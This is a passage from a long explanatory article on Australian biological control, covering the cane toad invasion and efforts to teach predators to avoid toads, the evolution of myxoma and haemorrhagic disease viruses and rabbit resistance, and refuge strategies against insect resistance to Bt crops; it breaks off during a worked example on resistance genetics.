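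Officials were slow to admit the failure. In 1938 Queensland's agriculture minister was satisfied that the toads were doing excellent work. By 1947 Bell, who had become the Bureau's director, conceded that they had "not been of much use in attacking cane beetles", but praised them for eating a different insect, the cane beetle borer, as well as cockroaches. He also credited them with greatly reducing the number of snakes, generally by poisoning those that ate them. Three years later the Bureau published a history of its first fifty years, in which Mungomery's chapter on insects did not mention the toad.

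In the 1950s growers widely adopted a more direct alternative to the toads, the synthetic insecticide benzene hexachloride. It protected the crop from the beetles until the Queensland government banned it in 1987, and growers still control the beetles with chemicals. The insecticide had its own drawbacks, as the ban suggests, but the government could end its use, while the toads remained.

### What the toads killed

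When threatened, a cane toad releases a heart-stopping poison from glands behind its head. Australia has no native toads, so most of its predators had never encountered this poison, and many die within minutes of biting a cane toad. The main victims are large animals that eat frogs. By 2020 the toads occupied more than 1.2 million square kilometres (Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine, 2020, *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*). They have since continued west through the Kimberley, in the north of Western Australia.

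Yellow-spotted monitors, lizards that can grow longer than a metre, have declined by more than 90% in some places after the toads arrived. Three studies of different freshwater crocodile populations found declines of 65%, 70% and 77%. These populations were badly affected, but others lost few or no crocodiles, at least at first, especially where the animals rarely hunt on land.

Even large losses are easy to miss. Researchers who counted crocodiles on the Daly River in the Northern Territory by day, early in the dry season, found no effect of the toads, but others who counted at night, later in the season, found a rapid 64% fall in numbers. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* that the toads had mostly killed small crocodiles, which are hard to see in daylight. The first survey of the toad's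 effect on Australian wildlife appeared only in 1975, forty years after the release. Shine, who has led much of the later research, considers the harm profound but warns that it is sometimes hard to separate from natural fluctuations in poorly known ecosystems.

Some predators have coped with the toads. Estuarine crocodiles can tolerate the poison, and water rats eat only the harmless parts of a toad. Since the toads arrived, red-bellied black snakes have become less likely to attack them and more resistant to the poison. The snakes' heads have also become smaller relative to their bodies, so they cannot swallow the largest and deadliest toads. Lace monitors, which live in the east, decline at first but are common again at many sites that toads have occupied for decades. Yellow-spotted monitors survive but mostly remain rare.

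To test how the two monitors live alongside the toads, Pettit and colleagues offered wild lizards toad legs and harmless food, such as chicken necks or eggs, at 41 sites across Australia. At sites without toads, 60% of the lizards ate the toad leg, but none did at sites with toads, although nearly all the lizards there took the harmless food. Lizards refused the legs as consistently at sites toads had reached about five years earlier as at sites toads had occupied for eighty years.

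The lizards may have learned to refuse toads, perhaps by eating one small enough to sicken them without killing them. Or the toads may have killed the bold lizards and left the cautious ones to breed. About 40% of the lizards in toad-free areas already refused the leg, so there was variation for selection to act on. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. Avoiding toads may also explain why monitors have not evolved resistance to the poison, though a tiny genetic change can make an animal highly resistant, since a lizard that never eats toads gains nothing from resistance.

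### How the invasion changed the toads

The invasion front advanced roughly 10 km a year in the early decades and now moves west at an estimated 40 to 60 km a year. Climate and terrain explain some of the increase, but the toads have also changed. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* reports that toads at the western front travel much farther than toads elsewhere. Toads in Hawaii, where the ancestors of all Australian cane toads came from, are fairly sedentary. Young toads raised in identical conditions still differ according to where their parents lived, so part of the difference is inherited.

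Biologists call the process spatial sorting. Suppose half the toads in a valley inherit a tendency to move 10 km a year and the other half 50 km, and all survive and breed equally well. A year later, every toad at the outer edge is fast. No slow toads have arrived there, so the fast ones can only mate with each other, and their young are mostly fast too. A few of the young inherit a tendency to go farther still, and they form next year's front. Over many generations, the front fills with the descendants of whichever toads got there first.

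Like ordinary selection, spatial sorting needs inherited variation, but it does not need the fast toads to leave more descendants. The toads at the front become faster because the fastest toads get there first, even if the average speed across the whole population stays the same. Ordinary selection may add to the effect, since the first arrivals find plenty of food and little competition. But a manager who looked only for differences in survival would miss the main cause.

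The evidence for faster movement is stronger than the evidence that every trait changed steadily from east to west. Early work reported that toads at the invasion front differed from those in the oldest populations in leg length and immune response, but later sampling across the whole range found that toads at the two ends resembled each other more than either resembled toads in between.

Forecasts based on the original toads therefore became inaccurate. In 1947 agriculture officials doubted that the toad could have reached Brisbane, because they thought southern Queensland was too dry for it to breed much. It now lives in deserts and has spread into cold mountain country in the southeast.

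Crowding has produced another change in the ponds behind the invasion front. A female lays up to 40,000 eggs at a time, often in water that already holds older tadpoles. These tadpoles eat the eggs and newly hatched young, which feeds them and removes later competitors. The young are in danger only briefly, because eggs hatch after about two days and the hatchlings become free-swimming tadpoles one or two days later.

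Australian tadpoles seek out hatchlings far more strongly than tadpoles from the toad's native range do, and Australian hatchlings pass through the vulnerable stage faster. Both changes make sense in ponds where other cane toads are the greatest danger to a tadpole. The defence has drawbacks, and *Mechanisms, costs, and carry‐over effects of cannibal‐induced developmental plasticity* examines how exposure to cannibals alters the development of the young that survive. The people who released 2,400 toads to eat beetles did not plan any of this, but researchers have since found a possible way to use the cannibalism to reduce toad numbers.

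### Killing toads

Volunteers have caught and killed cane toads in large numbers, but *Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads (Rhinella marina)* notes that the invasion front kept moving. Killing adults did not stop it because the survivors can lay so many eggs. Twenty females breeding at one pond could lay up to 800,000 eggs. If volunteers catch eighteen of them, the other two can still lay up to 80,000, and their tadpoles will have more food and face fewer cannibals.

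*Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas* argues that removing adult toads achieves little on its own, but that also targeting eggs and tadpoles could substantially reduce toad numbers in a limited area. Cane toad tadpoles respond to chemicals from their own species, so trappers can use these chemicals as lures that attract few native animals. Local control can be worthwhile on an island or around a town, but in 2010 the Australian government thought it unlikely that any method would ever control the toads across the whole continent.

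Gene editing could use the tadpoles' cannibalism to control cane toads. Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney have disabled a gene needed for metamorphosis, producing tadpoles that cannot turn into toads. These tadpoles would be released into breeding ponds, where they would eat toad eggs for longer than ordinary tadpoles do. They never become adults, so they cannot breed or pass on the edit, and managers could end the program by stopping releases. The method would be laborious because managers would have to keep restocking each pond. Any outdoor trial would need a licence from the national gene technology regulator.

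### Teaching predators to avoid toads

If people cannot remove the toads, they may still be able to change how the toads affect other animals. Many predators avoid a food after it has made them sick once. But the first toads to reach an area are large adults, and a predator that eats one dies before it can learn to avoid them. Young toads carry much less poison. Once toads have bred in an area, small ones are plentiful, and surviving predators can learn to leave toads alone by eating them, but by then most of the predators may be dead.

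In the "teacher toads" trial, researchers, wildlife managers and Indigenous rangers worked at seven sites in the Kimberley just ahead of the invasion. At three of them, they released about 200,000 toad eggs, tadpoles and young toads so that yellow-spotted monitors would meet small toads before large ones. The monitors survived the invasion at these sites but largely disappeared from the four untreated ones.

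Seven sites is a small sample, but the result is persuasive because the untreated lizards did what monitors had already done elsewhere. Releasing more of the pest to protect wildlife was reasonable here because toads were about to arrive anyway, and the release only meant that young ones appeared a season or so earlier. It would be indefensible on an island that toads had not reached and might never reach.

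Ward-Fear and colleagues used baits instead for freshwater crocodiles. They took dead toads, removed the head, poison glands and internal organs, and injected the legs with lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. They set out 2,395 of these baits in four gorge systems, hanging each just above the water for a night. They spaced the bait stations 50 to 100 metres apart, with at least one for every two crocodiles, so that large animals could not take everything. Each round lasted five nights. On the first and last nights, they also hung a piece of chicken at each station to check whether crocodiles that left the toad baits had learned to avoid toad or were just full.

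Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the fifth. The result was clearest in an isolated pool system, where on the last night they took 76% of the chicken baits but only 26% of the toad baits. Bait-taking fell more slowly where crocodiles could move in from unbaited stretches of river, probably because untrained animals kept arriving.

The effect on deaths is harder to judge. The toads had reached one of the gorges, Danggu, before the baiting began. Rangers on tour boats there found 60 dead crocodiles in 2019 and 63 in 2020, about 33% and 30% of the estimated population. In 2021, the year of the baiting, they found 12, three of them after the baiting ended. Ward-Fear and colleagues compare these three deaths, 1.5% of the population, with the 30% found dead in 2020, and report an immediate fall of 95%.

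That comparison is too generous because it sets the end of one dry season against the whole of another and leaves out the nine crocodiles that died earlier in 2021. Even including those nine, far fewer crocodiles died in 2021 than in 2020, so mortality may have been falling before the baits could have had much effect. The toads may have already killed the most vulnerable crocodiles, or some survivors may have learned to avoid toads without the baits. A fairer comparison uses 2022, the first full season after baiting. The rangers found 21 dead crocodiles that year, or 11% of the population, which is still only about a third of the earlier rate.

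At Roundwater, a nearby group of pools that the team left unbaited, the toads killed 20% of the crocodiles in 2020, 40% in 2021 and 36% in 2022. This contrast is the best evidence that the baits saved crocodiles, although Roundwater was the only comparison site and had few crocodiles, of which six to eight died each year. The team had wanted more comparison sites, but so many crocodiles were dying that they thought it wrong to leave other sites unbaited. At the other baited gorges, which the toads had only just reached, the team recorded eight deaths before or during the baiting and none afterwards.

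Teacher toads and baits both act through learning, so the protection does not pass to offspring. When the team baited one gorge again in 2022, the crocodiles took most of the baits at first but stopped sooner than they had the year before. Some had probably forgotten and needed a reminder. Ward-Fear and colleagues recommend repeating the baits for several years after toads arrive. After that, young toads from local ponds may teach the crocodiles without baits.

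### Breeding predators that avoid toads

The protection could last if it is inherited. The northern quoll, a spotted marsupial predator about the size of a small cat, has vanished from much of its range since the toads came, but a few populations in Queensland have survived alongside them. Captive-bred young with parents from toad-occupied areas were less likely to eat toad than those with parents from toad-free areas, although none had met a live toad. The avoidance is therefore at least partly inherited. Young with one parent from each group also tended to avoid toads.

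This suggests moving quolls that carry the trait into populations that the toads have not yet reached, a method called targeted gene flow. If 2% of a population of 500 quolls avoid toads and the toads kill the rest, ten quolls remain, and a fire or a bad year could easily wipe them out. If managers first raise the share to 20%, a hundred remain, and the population has a reasonable chance of recovering. The managers change only how many quolls have the trait when the toads arrive, and the toads still do the selecting.

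In 2017 the researchers tested this outdoors by releasing quolls bred from the two stocks onto Indian Island, in the Northern Territory, where toads already lived. Crossing distant populations can produce weaker offspring when each is adapted to different local conditions, but the researchers found no sign of this in the young born on the island. This result removes an objection to the method, but it does not show that a quoll population with these genes will survive an invasion that would otherwise have destroyed it. For now, there is better field evidence for teaching predators to avoid toads than for breeding them to do so, although the effects of breeding would last longer if it worked.

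### Closing off water ahead of the front

The most ambitious plan, described in Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026), would stop the toads from advancing at all. The Pilbara, southwest of the Kimberley, is a dry region with many species found nowhere else. Researchers led by Curtin University predict that toads will reach it by 2041 if nobody intervenes, and could then occupy three quarters of it and threaten 25 native species. To reach the Pilbara, the toads must pass through a narrow strip where the Great Sandy Desert meets the sea. Cattle stations provide the only dependable water in the strip, much of it in open dams where toads can drink and breed.

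The plan is to replace the dams with concrete tanks and troughs that cattle can use and toads cannot. A toad loses water quickly through its skin, so without the dams it should dry out before it can cross. Because the plan changes the habitat, nobody has to find or kill toads, or change what toads or predators inherit or learn. It is also easy to reverse, since a station owner can dig a new dam.

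Perth radio station 6PR reported in *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026) that the plan had its final funding and approval by early November 2026. It has not yet been tested against toads. The financial case is strong, because the researchers estimate that eradicating toads from the Pilbara after they had settled would cost billions of dollars and be virtually impossible. Islands off the Northern Territory also offer some encouragement, because the sea has kept toads off several of them and quolls still live there.

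A strip of dry land is a weaker barrier than the sea, because rain in an unusually wet year could fill natural pools and open a temporary route across it. Spatial sorting adds to the problem, because the toads that reach the barrier will descend from the fastest movers of the past ninety years. Some biologists have proposed a "genetic backburn", named after the fires that crews light to burn off the fuel ahead of a bushfire. Managers would release slower toads from the older populations just ahead of the front, so that the fast arrivals would breed with them and produce slower young before the invasion reached the dry strip. However, this would mean deliberately spreading toads into country they have not yet reached.

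The barrier's greatest weakness may be human transport. Toads hide in freight and building materials, and a truck can carry a breeding pair across the strip in a few hours. Whoever maintains the troughs will also have to monitor road traffic for as long as toads remain on the other side.

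## Viruses released against Australia's rabbits

Fifteen years after Queensland released its cane toads, government scientists tested a virus against another animal settlers had brought to Australia, the European rabbit. The virus killed almost every rabbit it infected and spread across the rabbit's Australian range within about five years. But viruses evolve quickly, as can fast-breeding animals like rabbits, so the effect weakened and Australia has needed new viruses since.

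### Fences, traps and poison

Settlers introduced a small group of wild rabbits from Britain in 1859, and within 70 years rabbits occupied about 70% of the continent. They ruined crops and pasture, ate tree seedlings and left bare soil that eroded. Colonial governments made landholders kill the rabbits on their land. According to the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions' *Benefits of Rabbit Biocontrol in Australia* (2021), people trapped rabbits, gassed them, collected bounties on them and tore up their burrows. At the height of the fencing boom, Australia had an estimated 320,000 kilometres of rabbit-proof fence. AuctionsPlus, an online livestock market, reports that shooting and blasting burrows also had limited success.

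These methods failed largely because rabbits breed so fast. In good conditions one pair can become 184 rabbits in 18 months, so a farmer who missed a few pairs, or whose neighbour did nothing, soon had to start again. The Centre puts the population at about 600 million by 1950, though nobody had counted the rabbits.

### The 1950 release

Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it gives a forest rabbit called the tapeti a harmless skin tumour. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a disease that suppresses the immune system, makes the head and eyelids swell, and usually kills within two weeks. These rabbits had no inherited defence because their ancestors had never been exposed to the virus. Mosquitoes and fleas spread the virus on their mouthparts after probing an infected rabbit's skin, but it does not multiply inside them.

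Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) review the history of the release in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. Trials in the 1930s failed, but they took place in dry country without mosquitoes. Between March and November 1950, researchers infected wild rabbits at five sites in the wetter Murray Valley, in the southeast. The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out, as the researchers had expected. In December it reappeared, and over the summer it spread through much of southeastern Australia. Floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country, and landholders probably helped spread the virus by moving sick rabbits.

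Nobody could measure how far rabbit numbers fell nationally that summer. Francis Ratcliffe, who led the government's wildlife research, and his colleagues drove for days through formerly infested country and saw only occasional survivors. They guessed that tens of millions of rabbits had died, but cautioned that they had little basis for this figure. Some local populations fell by 99% or more. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) put the overall reduction at more than 90% in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. In the early 1990s, before the second virus arrived, rabbits were still at perhaps 5% of their earlier numbers in farming districts and 25% in the drier rangelands.

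### How Fenner tracked the virus

If fewer infected rabbits die each year, the virus may have weakened, the rabbits may have become more resistant, or the weather may have changed. Frank Fenner, an Australian virologist, distinguished between these explanations by testing the virus and the rabbits separately.

To test the virus, his team injected low doses of virus from field samples into groups of five or six laboratory rabbits. These were the same species as the wild rabbits, but myxomatosis had not killed off the susceptible ones in each generation, so their susceptibility stayed roughly constant and any difference in the disease came from the virus. To test the rabbits, researchers kept the virus constant, infecting wild rabbits that had never had the disease with a stored strain.

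Six rabbits are too few to measure a death rate precisely. A virus that kills 95% of rabbits will kill all six about three times in four, so it will often look the same as one that kills 99.8%. Fenner therefore also used the average survival time, which differs between strains even when almost every rabbit dies. The resulting scale had five grades of virulence, which is how severely a pathogen harms its host.

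| Grade | Laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–28 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not defined |

The released strain killed an estimated 99.8% of infected rabbits. In *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues (2012) report that within two years, slightly milder strains that killed 90 to 99% dominated in the field, even though people kept releasing the more lethal virus. For the next 30 years, most samples were grade 3 and killed 70 to 95% of laboratory rabbits.

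### Why slower killing spread better

A standard formula from epidemiology helps to explain why the milder strains won:

R0 = βN/(μ + α + γ)

R0 is the number of rabbits that one infected rabbit infects when all the others are susceptible. N is the density of susceptible rabbits, and β is the rate at which an infected rabbit passes the virus to each of them, so βN is the number of new infections that one infected rabbit causes per day. The three terms in the denominator are the daily rates at which infected rabbits stop being infectious: μ is the death rate from other causes, α is the death rate from the disease, and γ is the recovery rate. Dividing 1 by their sum gives the average number of days a rabbit stays infectious.

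Three hypothetical strains, each with μ = 0.01, show how virulence affects R0. The first kills quickly, with α = 0.19 and γ = 0, so a rabbit is infectious for five days on average. If it infects 0.5 others a day, R0 is 2.5. The second strain kills more slowly, with α = 0.08 and γ = 0.01. Its rabbits are infectious for ten days, so at the same daily rate of infection R0 rises to 5, although the disease still kills 80% of them. The third strain is very mild, and the immune system soon clears it, with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.18. Its rabbits are again infectious for five days, but they have less virus in their skin and infect only 0.1 others a day. R0 is 0.5, so the strain dies out.

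Experiments with mosquitoes found a similar pattern. A mosquito picks up enough virus to pass on only if the rabbit's skin contains a very high concentration. Grade 1 viruses reached that concentration quickly but soon killed the rabbit, while grade 4 viruses stayed above it for much longer and spread best. The one grade 5 virus tested spread poorly, though it may not have been typical of mild strains in the field.

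Grade 3 viruses, not grade 4, were the most common in the wild. In a 2015 review, Kerr and colleagues identified resistance in rabbits as the most likely reason. A resistant rabbit controls the virus better, so a grade 3 strain affects it much as a grade 4 strain affects a laboratory rabbit. Experiments with fleas also suggested that the best sources of virus were rabbits that stayed sick for several weeks and then died, and that survivors were generally poor sources whichever strain they had carried.

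### Resistance in the rabbits

The disease left few rabbits to breed, and those few tended to carry genes that had helped them survive. At Lake Urana, in New South Wales, researchers tested successive generations with the same stored strain. It killed 90% of the rabbits at first, but only 26% after seven annual outbreaks. Resistant rabbits still caught the virus, but their immune systems slowed its spread through the body long enough to clear it.

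Cooke and colleagues combined 37 such trials from 1950 to 1995, adjusting for the lethality of the strain used in each. Resistance rose quickly for about ten years, levelled off for another ten to fifteen, and then rose again. Food shortages may explain the plateau, because rabbits overgrazed their pasture as they became numerous again. In the late 1960s, about a fifth of the adolescent rabbits at Lake Urana recovered from myxomatosis but soon died, apparently of hunger, before they could breed and pass on their resistance.

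The second rise came after managers began releasing European rabbit fleas in 1968 to spread the virus. The fleas carried it among young rabbits in winter, when cold makes the disease deadlier. Rabbit numbers fell again, then recovered as resistance grew.

A researcher named Rendel had predicted that the fleas would slow the evolution of resistance, because a deadlier disease leaves fewer resistant survivors. If almost every infected rabbit dies, most of the next generation's parents are rabbits that escaped infection by luck, which their offspring don't inherit. Farmers now deliberately use a related principle against crop pests. In Australia, resistance rose more slowly after the fleas arrived than during its first rise, though faster than during the plateau. In Britain, where fleas carried the virus from the start, resistance also developed more slowly at first.

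### The virus becomes more lethal again

Once most wild rabbits had some resistance, they might clear a mild virus before a mosquito could pick it up. This favoured strains that could overcome the rabbits' defences. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) compared viruses from the 1950s and the 1990s in laboratory rabbits with no resistance. Most of the 1990s samples, unlike those from the 1950s, caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system, similar to septic shock.

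Some of these viruses killed laboratory rabbits faster than the strain released in 1950. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) propose that the virus evolved to suppress inflammation in the skin, which let it multiply there for longer and spread from resistant rabbits. In a rabbit without resistance, the same suppression lets bacteria invade the organs unopposed. Kerr and colleagues tested viruses collected between 2012 and 2015, and all of them could cause this kind of sudden death, though they varied widely in virulence.

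The tests used laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved alongside the virus as wild rabbits had, so the results do not mean that myxomatosis became as deadly in the wild as it was in 1950. In wild rabbits, the 1990s viruses tended to cause fairly typical myxomatosis. Kerr and colleagues also warn that modern grades are not directly comparable with Fenner's, because the viruses now kill in a different way. Laboratory rabbits can also differ in resistance. Partway through their study, Kerr and colleagues had to change rabbit supplier, and the new rabbits turned out to have some natural resistance. They noticed because a virus that had previously killed every laboratory rabbit within about two weeks now killed more slowly.

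Managers also have outdated information about the rabbits' resistance. Researchers largely stopped testing wild rabbits for resistance in the 1990s, partly out of concern for animal welfare and partly because they had turned their attention to a second virus. Cooke and colleagues point out that nobody had measured resistance to myxomatosis for almost 30 years.

### The same experiment in Europe

In June 1952 a landowner in northwestern France infected two wild rabbits with a different strain of myxoma virus to clear an estate of rabbits. The virus spread across western Europe despite strenuous efforts to stop it, harmed rabbit farming, and reached Britain the next year. Britain's wild rabbit population fell by an estimated 99%.

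Milder strains appeared in Britain too, and rabbits then became resistant. By 1976 nearly 80% of rabbits from one British site survived a grade 3 virus. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2017), in *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*, found that some British viruses from 2008 to 2013 caused the same sudden collapse as the Australian ones. One of them killed laboratory rabbits in about 9 days on average, compared with 12.5 for the strain released in France. The Australian and British viruses evolved similar effects through largely different mutations, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Few other introductions have been repeated independently in this way.

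### Pathogens do not always become harmless

A myxoma virus that does little damage tends to leave little virus in the rabbit's skin, and the rabbit clears it sooner, so the mildest strain does not necessarily spread best. People have often cited myxomatosis as proof that pathogens evolve to become harmless, since a dead host cannot spread disease, and the tapeti, which barely suffers from the virus, seemed to be the end point. In 1983 Robert May and Roy Anderson, who developed much of the mathematics of infectious disease, pointed out that this outcome requires transmission and the length of the infectious period to be independent of virulence. In the formula, if β and γ stay fixed, every reduction in α raises R0, and a harmless strain spreads best.

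Selection favours the virus strains that spread best, and the level of virulence that helps a strain spread depends on the host and on how the virus travels. In European rabbits, that level was well below 99.8% lethality but far above zero, and it rose as the rabbits became resistant. In Penn State's *Rabbit virus has evolved to become more deadly, new research finds*, Andrew Read, one of the scientists who tested the later viruses, also concludes that viruses do not always evolve to become milder.

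### A second virus escapes

By the 1990s Australian scientists were testing another virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (RHDV), which destroys the liver, on Wardang Island, off South Australia. It escaped from the island in October 1995, before the trials had finished, and was established nationwide within 12 months. *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data* reports initial falls in rabbit numbers of more than 90%, but later monitoring found average reductions of 67% in drier areas and only 28% in wetter ones. A harmless related virus that already circulated in Australian rabbits gives partial protection, which may explain some of the difference.

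Unlike myxoma virus, RHDV did not become milder. In *Increased virulence of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus associated with genetic resistance*, Elsworth, Cooke and colleagues (2014) found that the virus had become more virulent over time in samples from one field site, probably in response to the rabbits' growing resistance. Insects also seem to pick up RHDV mainly from carcasses, so the virus can still spread after its host dies. The formula for R0 assumes that transmission ends at death, so it overstates how much killing the host reduces the virus's spread.

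Despite the virus's high virulence, some rabbit populations had returned to their earlier levels ten to fifteen years after it arrived, according to Elsworth in *Development of genetic resistance to rabbit haemorrhagic disease in wild rabbits*.

Managers responded by preparing to release a Korean strain called K5. Before they could, a new type, RHDV2, reached Australia in about 2014 from an unknown source. It can kill very young rabbits and rabbits that are immune to the first type, and it became the dominant strain within 18 months. Because managers had set up a monitoring network for K5, they could measure the effect of RHDV2 much better than anyone had measured the effect of myxomatosis in 1950. *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia* (Ramsey, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports that rabbit numbers had fallen by an average of 60% across 18 sites by 2018.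 At the six sites where counting continued until 2022, the average fall was 64%, though the data from one of them were also consistent with no fall.

K5, which managers released nationwide in 2017, did much less. PestSmart's *Key facts about rabbit biocontrol in Australia* reports an average reduction of 34% at release sites and notes that RHDV2 outcompeted K5 across the wider landscape. *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* describes a later trial at 13 sites in the Adelaide Hills, where rabbit numbers were 28% higher 77 days after release, a similar change to that at untreated sites. Many of the rabbits were probably already immune.

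Managers therefore had little control over their greatest successes. Myxomatosis spread after its trial appeared to have failed, RHDV escaped from quarantine, and RHDV2 arrived without their involvement. The one carefully planned national release of a new virus had the smallest effect. This record is a reason to doubt forecasts of what the next release will achieve. Planning still has value, though, since two of the three successful viruses were in Australia only because scientists had brought them there.

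As with the cactus moth, the harm depends on where a virus ends up. Australia has no native rabbits or hares for these viruses to kill. But RHDV2 has spread around the world and infects several species of hares and American cottontail rabbits. In Spain and Portugal, where European rabbits are native, specialised predators depend on them for food.

### What the viruses were worth

The Centre for Invasive Species Solutions estimates that myxoma virus and the first RHDV strain saved Australian agriculture A$81.8 billion in the sixty years to 2011, in 2020 prices. The calculation starts from the losses rabbits caused before 1950, about A$2 billion a year, and assumes the viruses cut those losses to about 15% of that level. *Rabbit Biocontrol 2017* (2017), from the national science agency CSIRO, cites A$70 billion in 2011 prices, which appears to be the same estimate before adjustment for inflation.

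A constant saving of 85% of A$2 billion would come to A$102 billion over sixty years, so the published figure does not assume that every year matched the best ones. It still depends on what would have happened without the viruses, which nobody can observe. If farmers would otherwise have found better poisons or cheaper ways to destroy burrows, the true benefit is smaller. But the estimate covers only agriculture. The Centre also credits the viruses with the recovery of native plants and small desert mammals, partly because foxes and feral cats became scarcer when they lost their main prey.

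Even if the estimate were several times too high, the viruses would still have been a major success. They reduced rabbit numbers across a continent where decades of direct killing had failed, and they spread without anyone treating each property. But they left enough rabbits to do serious damage. As few as one rabbit per square kilometre can harm seedlings of mulga, a slow-growing native tree, and rabbits still cost agriculture about A$200 million a year.

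Direct methods are therefore still necessary, and they work better locally once a virus has reduced rabbit numbers. CSIRO's *Biological control of rabbits* advises managers never to rely on biological control alone. In 2025 the Eyre Peninsula Landscape Board's *Drought support for Eyre Peninsula rabbit control* offered South Australian farmers free burrow destruction, poisoned oats and the K5 virus together.

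### Rabbit control in 2025 and 2026

According to Australian Wool Innovation's *Rabbit biocontrol strategy*, the national strategy calls for a new biological control agent every 10 to 15 years. In *Rabbit Control*, Janssen (2025) reports that CSIRO's Tanja Strive thinks each virus begins to lose its effect after about that long, and that rabbit numbers could be expected to rise again now that RHDV2 has been present for more than a decade.

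No replacement virus is ready, and Strive estimated that selecting, testing and registering one would take eight to ten years. CSIRO has sped up part of this work by growing rabbit caliciviruses, the family that includes RHDV, in organoids, which are small clusters of cells that mimic an organ. Researchers previously had to infect many live rabbits to measure how much infectious virus a sample contained.

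In February 2026 the Invasive Species Council's *Federal Budget submission 2026–27* asked for A$15 million over five years for the search. In July the federal ministers Collins and Ayres announced a A$4 million partnership, including A$2.6 million from the federal government, in *New national partnership to strengthen rabbit biocontrol*. Its first phase will look for promising RHDV variants and plan for the approvals that a release would need. A second phase, which depends on the success of the first, would test how well the variants work and what risks they pose.

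Strive estimates that even a search that began in 2025 would not deliver a new virus until 2033 to 2035, about twenty years after RHDV2 arrived. That gap is much longer than the strategy calls for. CSIRO researchers are also exploring genetic methods of control, but they expect to need several more viruses before those methods are ready.

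## Refuges that slow insect resistance to engineered crops

Australia's rabbits evolved resistance to myxoma virus while managers focused on how many rabbits it killed. In the mid-1990s, when seed companies began selling crops that make their own insecticide, regulators expected insects to evolve resistance too and wrote rules to slow it. The main rule requires refuges, areas farmers leave free of the insecticide. This is the clearest case of officials managing selection on purpose. Refuges are meant to keep the pests' inherited traits from changing while the crop reduces their numbers.

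The crops carry genes from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, a bacterium that infects some insects. When a susceptible caterpillar or beetle larva eats the plant, the Bt protein binds to its gut and kills it. The proteins have little or no effect on people and most other animals, and growers had already used them in sprays for decades. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik 2025) reports that Bt varieties made up 86% of US corn in 2024 and 94% of Indian cotton in 2019.

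A Bt plant makes the toxin in most of its tissues all season, and several of the main pests eat almost only corn or cotton. So most of these insects eat the toxin in every generation, and any that can survive it have a large advantage. In 1997 researchers used models to predict that pests could become resistant in as little as three years.

### How a refuge works

A refuge is usually a patch of ordinary corn or cotton near the Bt crop. Susceptible insects survive and breed in the refuge, which slows resistance because of how insects inherit it. An insect inherits two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and the different versions of a gene are called alleles. In the simplest case, one allele gives resistance and the other leaves the insect susceptible.

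The strategy works best when the resistance allele is rare, when resistance is recessive (an insect needs two copies of the allele to survive on the crop), and when the few resistant insects that emerge from the Bt crop mate with susceptible ones from the refuge. The offspring of these matings carry only one copy, so the crop kills them.

Whether resistance is recessive depends partly on how much toxin the plant produces. A larva with one copy of a resistance gene may survive a weak dose but die from a strong one. US regulators therefore wanted a "high dose", and *Why Regulators Lost Track and Control of Pesticide Risks* reports that companies initially had to show that their plants reliably killed 99.9% of the target insects.

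*Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) points out that matings between resistant insects and susceptible ones from the refuge lower the heritability of resistance, because the resistant parents have offspring that cannot survive on the crop. The refuge also weakens selection, since most of the next generation's parents never ate the toxin.

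### A worked example

Suppose one in a thousand copies of the gene is the resistance allele, and there are 10 million larvae on Bt plants and 500,000 in refuges. For simplicity, suppose also that the toxin is the only cause of death. With random mating, about one larva in a million has two copies of the allele and about one in 500 has a single copy.

If resistance is recessive, about 10 larvae survive on the Bt plants. They join 500,000 insects from the refuges, which carry about 1,000 resistance alleles among their million copies of the gene. The 10 survivors add 20 more resistance alleles, so the frequency rises from 0.001 to about 0.00102. Each survivor has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of mating with another survivor.

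If half of the larvae with one copy of the resistance allele also survive, the Bt plants produce about 10,000 carriers instead of 10. The allele's frequency then rises in one generation to about 0.011, roughly ten times its starting value.

| Case | Survivors from Bt plants | Survivors from refuges | Allele frequency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recessive resistance, with refuges | about 10 | 500,000 | 0.00102 |
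| Half of the one-copy larvae also survive | about 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.011 |
| Recessive resistance, no refuges | about 10 | none | 1 |

Without a refuge, the crop still kills all but 10 larvae, but the survivors can mate only with each other, so all their descendants are resistant. In a real landscape, the survivors might never find mates, or susceptible insects might fly in from elsewhere. A farmer would see excellent pest control that summer with or without the refuge.

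### How small departures speed up resistance

The conditions never hold perfectly. Campagne, Smouse and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of violated high‐dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance*, studied what happens when they are slightly wrong. They describe the tendency of like to mate with like by a number F, which is zero when mating is random. If q is the frequency of the resistance allele, the share of offspring with two copies is

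q² + Fq(1 − q)

When q is 0.001 and F is zero, one larva in a million is resistant, so the 10 million larvae on Bt plants include about 10 resistant ones. If F is only 0.01, they include about 110. Resistant insects could easily mate with each other often enough to produce that F if they emerge in the same field and pair up before flying far.

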